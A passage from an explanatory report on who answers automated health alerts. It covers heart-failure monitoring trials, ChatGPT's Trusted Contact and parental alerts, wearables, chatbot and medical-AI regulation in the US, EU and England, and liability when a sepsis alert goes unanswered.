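But patient selection does not easily explain the ALLEVIATE-HF result, because that trial also recruited people with recent signs of worsening heart failure. In 68% of them, the heart still pumped out a normal share of its blood with each beat. IN-TIME took only people with weak pumping, but TIM-HF2 took people with weak or normal pumping, so this difference does not fully explain the results either. The patients in the infection trial were not at low risk, since more than a third went back into hospital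 within 90 days.

Weak treatment after alerts is the explanation that fits the most results. Nurses in ALLEVIATE-HF could start only one kind of drug, for four days. Many OptiLink HF patients got no appropriate treatment, and many alerts in the infection trial seem to have ended in a referral. In TIM-HF2, by contrast, staff could adjust any drug and see from the next day's readings whether the change had worked. Trials of pressure sensors in the artery to the lungs also fit this explanation. In CHAMPION, one of these trials, doctors adjusted treatment according to regular pressure readings, and hospital stays for heart failure fell by 39%, Spethmann and colleagues report.

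Long-term drugs may also matter more than responding quickly to fluid build-up. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results of TIME-HF, a trial in India in which nurses used mobile health tools to get more patients onto the recommended heart failure drugs. Deaths over two years fell by 22%. The programme aimed to improve treatment for everyone in it, whether or not they had triggered an alert.

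IN-TIME is the main problem for this explanation, because its patients did better without any set treatment. But its alerts covered specific faults, such as abnormal heart rhythms and too little pacing, which a doctor can often correct by changing a drug or reprogramming the device. A general warning of high risk gives the doctor much less information about what to correct. TIM-HF is also a problem, because deaths did not fall even though its staff could offer more than a short course of diuretics. Most likely, a service needs both an effective treatment and patients who are ill enough to benefit from it.

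A trial could distinguish between these explanations by recruiting only people with a recent hospital stay and randomly assigning them to one of two responses to an alert. One group would get the four-day diuretic course. In the other, a doctor would review all of the patient's treatment within 48 hours and could change any of it. If both groups did equally badly compared with usual care, the case for better treatment as a remedy would be weaker.

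### Measuring the response as well as the alert

Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer, in an editorial published with ALLEVIATE-HF, draw the lesson that "alerts are not treatment". They want future trials to treat the whole path from alert to action as the thing being tested, and to decide in advance to measure:

- the time until someone acknowledges the alert
- the time until someone responds
- the share of alerts that staff act on within 48 to 72 hours
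- how often staff override an alert
- their reasons for deferring action
- whether they complete each step of escalation

These figures would have exposed the problems in OptiLink HF early enough to fix some of them. In routine care, Germany already requires heart failure monitoring centres to process an alert within 24 hours, and the patient's doctor must be told of any need for action within 48 hours. But for most patients the centres have to check the data only five days a week, a slower service than the one that reduced deaths in TIM-HF2.

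Interpreting the other figures requires knowing why staff deferred action. A nurse who withholds diuretics from someone with pneumonia makes the right decision but lowers the share of alerts acted on. A service that sets a target for that share without recording reasons may push nurses to give diuretics to patients who should not have them.

A good score on these measures would not guarantee that patients benefit either. The teams in the infection trial responded to nearly every alert, but their patients did no better. A service therefore also needs to record which treatment each patient got, whether they took it, and whether they had improved a few days later.

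## Who responds when a consumer chatbot or wearable raises the alarm?

All the services described so far have a clinic or hospital behind them, even if nobody there is looking at the alerts. A chatbot company or smartwatch maker usually has no medical records for its users and no staff who can visit them or prescribe. When its software detects danger, the alert can go to the user, a relative or friend, an emergency service, or the company's own staff.

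About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.2 million people have such conversations each week.

### How Trusted Contact works

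Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to choose someone for its developer, OpenAI, to notify if they seem to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe these steps:

1. The user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address, and preferably a phone number too.
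2. The person gets an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it.
3. Software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If it flags one, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may notify the contact. The notice encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start.
5. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
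6. If the reviewers also think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing from the conversation.

Human review matters because the software would otherwise send many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people have named a contact, and 150 of them (0.15%) discuss suicidal plans in a given week. Software that catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Without a reviewer, about seven out of eight messages would frighten a friend or relative unnecessarily.

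At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 189 hours a week, enough to keep slightly more than one reviewer working around the clock. With ten million people enrolled, more than 110 reviewers would have to be working at any one time. OpenAI calls its team small. It told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

### What happens if the contact does not respond?

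If a trusted contact doesn't see OpenAI's alert, apparently nothing more happens. The company's help pages describe no reminder, no second contact and no call to the emergency services. *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who cannot reach the user to try another method, ask another trusted person to check, or call the emergency services if the danger may be immediate. That is good advice, but it only helps a contact who has read the message. If the contact is asleep or on a plane, nobody is responsible for noticing that the alert is unread.

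The published steps also give the contact, who may have accepted the role months earlier, no way to accept a particular alert or report back afterwards. OpenAI may therefore never find out whether anyone reached the user, which makes it hard to tell whether the feature works.

The one-hour aim covers only the review, not the time help takes to arrive, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for nights. An hour is quick compared with most home monitoring, but someone close to a suicide attempt may have only minutes. After the review, a message sent at 03:00 could go unread on a silenced phone until morning, or longer if the user supplied only an email address.

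The responders' competence is harder to judge. A ward nurse can see both the readings and the patient, but here that information is split between the reviewer, who sees the conversation, and the contact, who knows the user. OpenAI describes its reviewers as specially trained but does not mention clinical qualifications. The contact gets guidance on asking directly about suicide, listening, and offering to call a crisis line together. But the sample message doesn't indicate how urgent the danger is, so a contact at work can't tell whether to phone at lunchtime or leave immediately.

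OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone, and ChatGPT still refers people to crisis lines. Even so, a backup would be fairly easy to add. The user could name a first and second contact, and the message could include a button to confirm that the recipient is getting in touch. If neither contact pressed it within 15 minutes, a crisis counsellor could contact the user, provided the user had agreed to this when signing up. However, a friend who pressed the button might feel responsible for keeping the user alive, and fewer people might accept the role. OpenAI's current message tells contacts that they do not have that responsibility.

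### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of a similar system for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 can link their accounts. If the software detects possible self-harm and trained staff see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

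The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). If the teenager ends it, the parent is notified but gets no further safety alerts.

When the controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably reach parents hours after a worrying conversation. OpenAI's later goal of one hour for Trusted Contact would be a clear improvement if the company meets it for both groups.

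OpenAI's alerts for teenagers and adults differ mainly in what may happen if nobody answers. In 2025 the company was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents. According to ConsumerAffairs, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that calling the authorities in such a case might be "very reasonable". The descriptions of Trusted Contact mention no such step for adults.

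In February 2026 Meta announced that it would alert parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide or self-harm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Repeated searches are a cruder signal than a conversation, but Meta can detect them without an employee reading a private exchange.

### Watches and glucose monitors

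Some wearables contact someone else if the user doesn't respond to an alert. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call for help. If the wearer then stays still for about a minute, the watch calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the location. Afterwards it texts the wearer's emergency contacts. The emergency line is staffed all night, and the dispatcher who answers can send an ambulance.

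A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn by people with diabetes, works more like Trusted Contact. The wearer can use a phone app to share readings with chosen followers, such as a parent or partner, whose phones sound an alarm when the glucose level is too low. Followers can see the reading and whether it is rising or falling. They usually know what to do, because the treatment for a mild low is sugar. But no clinic takes over if they all sleep through the alarm.

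| System | Who gets the alert | What they learn | If they do not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | One chosen adult | That the user may have discussed suicide | No further step described |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | A linked parent | That the teenager may be in acute distress | In 2025, OpenAI was considering calls to emergency services |
| Watch with fall detection | The wearer, then the emergency services | That the wearer has fallen, and where | The dispatcher can send an ambulance |
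| Glucose monitor | The wearer and chosen followers | The glucose reading and its trend | No professional backup by default |

A chatbot company can't easily copy the watch's approach. The watch can quickly check for a false alarm by detecting whether the wearer moves, and it has the wearer's location. A chatbot user who stops typing may be in danger or may have gone to bed. An unexpected police visit could also frighten or endanger a person who only wanted to talk, so a mistaken call to the emergency services could do more harm than a mistaken message to a friend. That risk is a good reason to have a reviewer check before calling the emergency services, but it doesn't justify stopping after one unanswered message.

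### Why a friend, and what could go wrong?

The first argument for alerting a friend is that some people confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A crisis line can help only people who contact it, whereas a friend can contact the user first, knows what is normal for them, and can visit them at home.

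Some evidence suggests that users want this. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. NPR reports that they wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already belonged to peer support groups and knew the value of talking to people. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up, partly because suicidal people often believe they are a burden.

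This seems to me the most serious weakness, because the people who most need someone alerted are probably the least likely to have named a contact. Trusted Contact is also easy to miss. An NPR producer who set up a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked the chatbot about it, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. As of September 2026, the feature did not work in voice conversations. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thinks OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Doctors' surgeries already ask new patients for an emergency contact.

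Asking for consent in advance makes the alert less intrusive. Keeping the transcript private also helps, because users might say less if they expected a friend to read it. But strangers at OpenAI may still read the conversation. The notice at step 4 tells users beforehand, though some may then stop talking or switch chatbots. Users can remove a contact at any time, so some could presumably do so before the review is finished.

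Reviewers can reject false alarms, but they never see the conversations that the software misses. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no highly accurate method for predicting suicide at this scale outside strict clinical settings. Language models do well when someone states a plan but are inconsistent with vaguer remarks. In one test, when a user mentioned wondering about death lately, the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information. Better detection may require companies to analyse more private conversations and keep more of the data, which conflicts with state privacy laws that restrict inferences about a person's mental health.

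A relative who receives alerts can also be part of the danger. An adult can avoid naming a violent partner as a contact, but a partner who seemed safe at enrolment may become controlling later, and the user has to remember to remove them. Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted. If a teenager is in despair because of abuse at home, an alert to the abuser could make things worse. Leaving out the transcript only partly protects the teenager, since a parent can demand to see the phone. A reviewer who reads about abuse needs another adult or a child protection service to contact instead. OpenAI's announcement of parental alerts does not mention an alternative contact for these cases.

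Lockman still thinks the feature could help some people, but wants to see research on its impact before believing that it saves lives.

### What US state laws require

By 1 September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of the laws define these as systems that maintain a human-like relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

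None of these laws appears to require a person at the company to assess or answer the alert. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* accepts "automated or human mediated responses", and Washington's law offers a similar choice, according to Mayer Brown (2026). An automatic message giving the number of the national crisis line, 988, can therefore be enough for a first response.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when the signs are repeated or severe. Georgia's law does not define escalation, so a company might argue that a more insistent automatic message is enough. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot itself should intervene further if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

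The charity Lines for Life, which runs a teen-to-teen crisis service and campaigned for the Oregon law, describes the law as connecting teenagers in crisis to human care, but this happens only if the teenager follows the link. A crisis line solves the problems of competence and hours because it has trained staff and is open all night. However, its staff don't know about a user who never gets in touch, so the person in danger has to make contact, as with safety-netting by clinics.

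California has since gone further for children with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators will have to notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if they know the child has already self-harmed, according to the California State Senate. Most requirements start in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

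Adam's Law requires companies to notify a person, but not to employ someone to respond. The published summaries mention no backup if a parent doesn't answer. Adults in California still get only the referral that an earlier state law requires.

Georgia and Oregon will make companies publish how many crisis referrals they issue each year, but regulators will not be able to tell from this number how many people went on to speak to a counsellor. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the software raises many false alarms.

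## What must developers and health providers arrange before an alert system is used?

The rules for hospital alert systems are more detailed than the chatbot laws but leave a similar gap. The EU, England and the United States all regulate the software, and some of their rules also cover user training. None of the main rules sets a deadline for answering an alert or expressly requires anyone to be available at night.

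| Rules | Named responder | Response time | Out-of-hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People who oversee the system, not necessarily those who answer alerts | None | Not stated |
| England's standards for health software | A clinical safety officer, who manages risks in advance | None described | None described |
| Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | None | None | None |
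| Joint Commission's AI guidance and certification (US, voluntary) | None described | None described | None described |

### How the EU AI Act splits the work

An AI alert that counts as a medical device comes under both the EU's Medical Device Regulation and its AI Act. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, the device regulation places no duties on the people who use a device, but the AI Act places duties on the health provider. In a hospital, this means the institution rather than the nurse or doctor who reads the alert. The developer is usually the company that sells the product under its own brand, even if another firm built the model. A hospital that builds its own alert would presumably have the duties of both developer and health provider.

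The Act covers only AI, so it would cover a model that has learned to predict sepsis from past records, but probably not software that adds up NEWS2 points by a fixed rule.

Developers have to design for human oversight. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
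- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in a particular case
- stop it safely

The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For a sepsis alert, the developer might include a screen that shows which readings raised the score, and specify that a hospital nurse must repeat those readings before anyone prescribes antibiotics.

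*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it has to make sure they are relevant and representative, which is difficult on a ward where nurses often don't record the breathing rate. It must tell staff and their representatives before it starts using the system. Nurses may well have questions, because the logs could show how long each of them took to accept an alert.

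It is less clear whether overseeing the system includes answering its alerts. A nurse who checks a patient and decides that a sepsis alert is false has interpreted the system's output and overridden it, so she is probably one of the people the hospital has to train and support. But a hospital could name a specialist to review the system's performance on weekdays and argue that this is the oversight the Act requires.

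The best argument for night cover is the wording of Article 14, which says people must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". So if an alert system runs at 03:00, somebody competent should be able to oversee it then. But Article 14 only requires the product to be designed to allow this oversight, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. A regulator might therefore accept a specialist on call at home.

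If the developer's instructions require someone who can prescribe to assess every alert within 30 minutes, day and night, the hospital has to arrange it. Developers have a commercial reason to leave out such a requirement, because a product that needs five or six extra nurses is harder to sell. But if the evidence for an alert comes from hospitals with a dedicated response nurse, the developer should state this in the instructions, because a hospital without such a nurse cannot assume that its patients will benefit in the same way.

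### When the EU duties start

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates:

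- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices

Triage of emergency patients is on the list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date applies. The European Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until July 2026, give the example of a system that prioritises emergency department patients, even if it does not assess them clinically. If a triage tool is also a medical device, it has to meet both sets of requirements at once, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). So a triage tool would not get until 2028 to comply just because it is a medical device.

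A sepsis alert could fall under either date. On a surgical ward, it warns about a patient already admitted, which does not look like emergency triage, so 2028 is more likely. In an emergency department, the same software might determine whom a doctor sees next, so 2027 is more likely. Osborne Clarke adds that the draft treats an entire system as high-risk if one of its modules is meant for a listed use. A developer that sells one product for both settings should therefore plan for December 2027.

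Older products may be exempt for much longer. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which may apply to systems in many public hospitals. The exemption may discourage improvements, because a developer that significantly redesigns a poor alert takes on all the new duties.

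### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

The AI Act's requirements "remain directly applicable" to medical devices, as Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices in Europe, points out. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to remove most of these direct requirements and regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, but the Omnibus moved only machinery to the part of the Act where most requirements no longer apply directly.

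The proposal is still going through the legislature. Several member states support it, though some want to change the Commission's proposed powers to write detailed AI rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules for AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament plans to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the member states can start.

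For alert systems, the committee's point about health institutions is probably the most important part of the reform. Device law already regulates manufacturers, so the EU could fairly easily add the developer's design duties to it. But device law gives hospitals no duties as users. If Article 26 stopped applying and nothing replaced it, these EU laws would no longer require a hospital to give anybody the training and authority to oversee an alert system.

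### England's two safety standards

England also divides the work between developers and health providers, through two standards dating from 2009. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their software. The current versions came out in 2018 and cover clinical decision support, according to NHS England's consultation page.

DCB0129 requires the developer to assess and manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the health provider to assess and manage the risks of using the software in its own service.

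The standards are less binding than some official guidance suggests. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must, for now, only "have regard to" them, which means taking them seriously but not necessarily following every part. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, however, tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Parliament has since created powers to make new or revised standards binding. These powers have covered health bodies since July 2025 and IT suppliers since February 2026, and NHS England expects to use them when it revises the two standards. The legal difference may matter little to developers in practice, because the NHS expects them to meet the standard before it adopts their products.

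A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it changes anything. The 11 focus groups it held in 2025 with developers, health providers and safety officers found that the standards lacked rules on AI, that monitoring after launch needed strengthening, and that nobody adequately checked whether organisations complied.

The government is also planning wider reform, and on 6 October 2026 it accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) describes a shift towards checking products throughout their use instead of mainly before sale, but the detailed rules do not exist yet.

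A clinical safety officer is a named person who does not answer alerts overnight, but a good risk assessment can lead to better night cover. For the surgical patient, the hospital's safety officer might identify the risk that the alert reaches a nurse who cannot prescribe while the registrar is operating. The hospital would then have to judge how often this could happen and how much harm it could do, and might arrange for a second doctor or a remote prescriber. A safety officer who checks only whether the software calculates the score correctly would miss this risk.

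NICE's sepsis guideline sets English hospitals a deadline for treating this patient, whether or not they use alert software.

### What US regulators and accreditors require

The FDA regulates software for clinicians as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse images, signals or continuous readings. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations without directing the clinician. The clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently.

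A sepsis alert fails this test. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. Its other examples include software that detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, and software that predicts hospital stays for heart failure from daily home readings.

Time pressure is one of the main reasons, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its conclusion. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This can lead staff to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert has appeared. The FDA generally would not enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from factors such as weight and smoking,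 but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The January update relaxed the rules for some software that makes a single recommendation, but time-critical alerts do not benefit because the software must still meet all the other conditions. An earlier version, issued on 6 January, had already removed most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the condition on recommendations. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) concluded that such software was still more likely to count as a device, because the FDA had added time pressure to the condition on independent review.

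The FDA regulates these alerts more strictly because clinicians have so little time. If an alert product counts as a device, its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, but the hospital is not obliged to answer the alerts. The FDA's guidance does not cover whether a clinician is available at all, and it is a non-binding statement of the FDA's interpretation of the law.

Hospital staffing is closer to the work of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The 2025 version of its patient safety goal on critical test results came close to what alerts need. It required each hospital to write down who reports a dangerous result, to whom and how quickly, and then to check whether staff kept to those times. The goal covered test results, such as a very high potassium level, not a computer's prediction that a patient may get worse, but a hospital could easily write the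 same kind of rule for its alerts.

The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance on AI, written with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is less specific about responses to alerts. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, lists the guidance's subjects as governance, privacy, data security, safety reporting, and risk and bias. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that hospitals should test AI on local data and train staff for their particular roles.

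In 2026 the Joint Commission also launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. It applies to organisations, not products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The standards cover monitoring and training, but the published summary mentions no response times or night cover, so a certificate does not show that anyone answers a hospital's alerts out of hours.

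### Who does what for one sepsis alert?

Suppose an EU hospital buys an AI sepsis alert for its surgical wards, and the AI Act's duties are in force. The Act leaves most of the practical arrangements open, so this division of responsibilities is only one reasonable way to settle them. An English hospital could use most of it in its DCB0160 risk assessment.

| Task | Developer | Hospital | Who is in charge at the hospital |
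|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Reports the true and false alerts expected at each threshold | Tests the thresholds on its own patients and chooses one | The senior doctor for sepsis |
| Keeping the rota | Makes the software show any role that nobody has signed in to | Fills every shift and records swaps | The out-of-hours manager |
| Training staff | Explains what the score means and when it is unreliable | Trains people for their roles before their first shift | The lead nurse for education |
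| Detecting failed delivery | Monitors the software and the data it receives | Tests the whole route to the responder's phone | The IT manager by day, the night coordinator at night |
| Reporting incidents | Investigates and warns other hospitals | Reports the incident and suspends the system if necessary | The patient safety manager |

#### The threshold

Only the hospital knows how many patients its staff can see, so it should run the software for several weeks without showing anyone the alerts and count how many it produces. Suppose a low threshold would produce an average of 12 alerts a night, a higher one would produce five, and the response nurse can assess eight. If alerts arrive independently, there would be more than the nurse could assess on about 84% of nights with the low threshold and 7% with the higher one. The senior doctor might choose the higher threshold, but should also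 record how many patients with sepsis it would have missed, so that the hospital knows the risk it is accepting.

A software update can change the number of alerts even if the threshold stays the same. If the new version gives most patients slightly higher scores, more of them will exceed the threshold. The contract should require the developer to give the hospital notice of updates and let it repeat the silent test.

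The hospital also needs to use the product only for its intended purpose. If it used the sepsis score to decide who gets an intensive care bed, for example, it might take on the developer's legal duties.

#### The rota

Before the system goes live, the out-of-hours manager should have a complete rota for its first month. Each shift needs a first responder and a prescriber, each with a backup. If a shift has no prescriber, the hospital can find one, postpone the launch or start with the wards that have full cover. Launching with the gap unfilled would leave a nurse with an alert and no prescriber to call.

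#### Training

EU law already requires developers and health providers to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus kept this duty but softened it, and no particular level of knowledge is required, so the hospital has to decide what each role needs. Nurses need to know how to accept an alert, what to check and whom to call. Doctors need to know which patients the model handles badly. The night coordinator has to practise what to do when the system fails.

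Everyone should also discuss at least one real case of sepsis that the software missed. Otherwise staff may assume that a patient is safe because there was no alert, which is the second kind of automation bias that concerns the FDA.

Agency nurses and newly arrived doctors are easy to overlook when arranging training. The software could stop people from signing in as responders until they have finished the training, but this might leave the role empty at the start of a night shift. The manager should therefore check everyone's training when writing the rota.

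#### Failed delivery

The developer can see whether its software is running and receiving data, but usually cannot tell whether a nurse's phone has a flat battery. The hospital therefore needs to test the whole route from the software to the responder's phone. Suppose the software sends a silent test message to each phone every 15 minutes, and two missed replies in a row trigger a warning to the night coordinator over a different network. A fault could then go unnoticed for up to about 30 minutes, which is half the time allowed for antibiotics in severe sepsis. Testing every five minutes would reduce this to about ten.

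Test messages do not show whether a model has stopped producing alerts. With an average of five alerts a night, fewer than one night in 100 should pass without any. The night coordinator should treat such a night as a possible fault and ask the developer to check that new readings are still reaching the software.

#### Incidents

If the hospital identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to inform the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must also suspend use. Someone therefore needs the authority to switch the alert off at any hour, including overnight. That person also has to tell the wards it is off, because nurses who rely on the alert will need to go back to calculating scores and calling for help themselves.

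What the hospital must report is less clear when the software worked but the rota sent the alert to a doctor who had gone home. The hospital should tell the developer anyway, because other hospitals may be making the same mistake and the developer may be able to prevent it with a better sign-in screen.

The investigation will depend on the logs. The Act's six-month minimum covers logs that the AI system generates automatically, which may end when the alert leaves the software. If a separate paging system carries the message, the hospital should keep that system's records too, along with the times of the assessment and the first dose of antibiotics. It should keep all of these for much longer than six months, since a patient or family may not seek compensation until years later.

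## Who is answerable when an alert goes unanswered and a patient is harmed?

The hospital usually bears the most responsibility, because it decides how many people are on duty and who gets an alert that the first person cannot take. The nurse may have done nothing wrong. The developer risks liability mainly if its software was badly designed, changed without warning or failed to deliver the message. None of the court cases described here involved a predictive score, so the best guides are cases about bedside alarms and ordinary hospital software.

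### A death after a correct alert

Suppose the surgical patient's 02:00 alert is correct and reaches his nurse's phone, but she is giving chest compressions to another patient and does not answer. The hospital has not set up a backup chain, so the alert goes to nobody else. A healthcare assistant finds him unresponsive at 04:30, and he dies of sepsis that morning.

The patient's family could sue the nurse and the hospital for negligence. The details differ between countries, but in English and American law the family has to prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position, and thereby caused the harm.

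The nurse clearly owed him a duty, but it is doubtful that she breached it. A careful nurse would not leave a patient in cardiac arrest to check on one who was awake when she last saw him. The family's best argument is that she could have asked a colleague to look at her phone. The case against her would be much stronger if she had returned to routine work at 02:40 without checking the alert.

The hospital also owed him a duty, and it usually has to pay for its employees' negligence as well as its own. The hospital's own breach is easier to prove, because any hospital can foresee that a nurse will sometimes be busy with an emergency, and sending an unanswered alert to the nurse in charge after five minutes would cost almost nothing. The hospital could reply that the rules on alert systems do not expressly require a backup, and that two emergencies at once would stretch any ward's staff. This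 is a reasonable defence of its staffing but a weak defence of sending the alert to only one phone.

Causation is the hardest part to prove, because the family generally has to show that he would probably have lived with prompt treatment. Suppose 15 in 100 patients like him die if they get antibiotics by 03:00, and 20 in 100 die if they get them after 04:30. Prompt treatment would have saved five of those 20, so the chance that the delay killed him is only 25%. The family would lose unless something about his own illness made the delay more dangerous, even though such delays kill five patients in every 100. The delay would be the more likely cause only if more than 30 in 100 died with late treatment. Some legal systems, however, compensate families for a lost chance of survival.

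In a product liability claim, the family doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and requires the developer to pay compensation if a defective product causes death or injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

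An alert that was correct and arrived on time does not look defective. The family could point out that courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose, but the developer would probably have the better argument, that an alert's purpose is to warn and this one did. If the software had no way of passing on an unanswered alert, however, a court might well find the design unsafe, because nurses are normally busy when they use it. The hospital's mistakes would then not reduce what the developer owed the family. The developer might have to pay the full amount and try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

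### What has happened in real cases

Claims about unanswered bedside alarms have cost hospitals and their insurers large sums. Claims Journal (2011) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital's insurer paid $850,000 after nurses did not respond to alarms on an 89-year-old man's heart monitor and he died. The settlement covered the hospital and the doctors and nurses involved. In Philadelphia, a 19-year-old intensive care patient won far more, according to the law firm Kline & Specter's *$20,015,000 Verdict Including $15,000 in Punitive Damages* (2024). He alleged that nurses had left his alarm unanswered for four to six minutes, causing permanent brain damage. A delay is easier to blame for an injury that follows within minutes than for a death from sepsis hours later.

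Conor Hylton, a 26-year-old dental student, died in August 2024 in a Connecticut intensive care unit that relied on doctors working by video at night. His parents are suing Yale New Haven Health and Northeast Medical Group, according to Moritz in *Telehealth ICU Sued for Death of Dental School Student*. They allege that the doctor called from elsewhere in the hospital at about 04:30 did not know where the unit was and had to ask for directions (*Patient Dies in Telehealth ICU With No Doctors Present*). If this is true, the hospital had never tested its backup plan.

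Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit* reports that the parents also cite an investigation by state and federal inspectors. Inspectors can criticise a hospital for having no backup without proving that this gap caused a particular death, so they may be able to act where the surgical patient's family would lose a lawsuit.

#### A monitoring order that started the next morning

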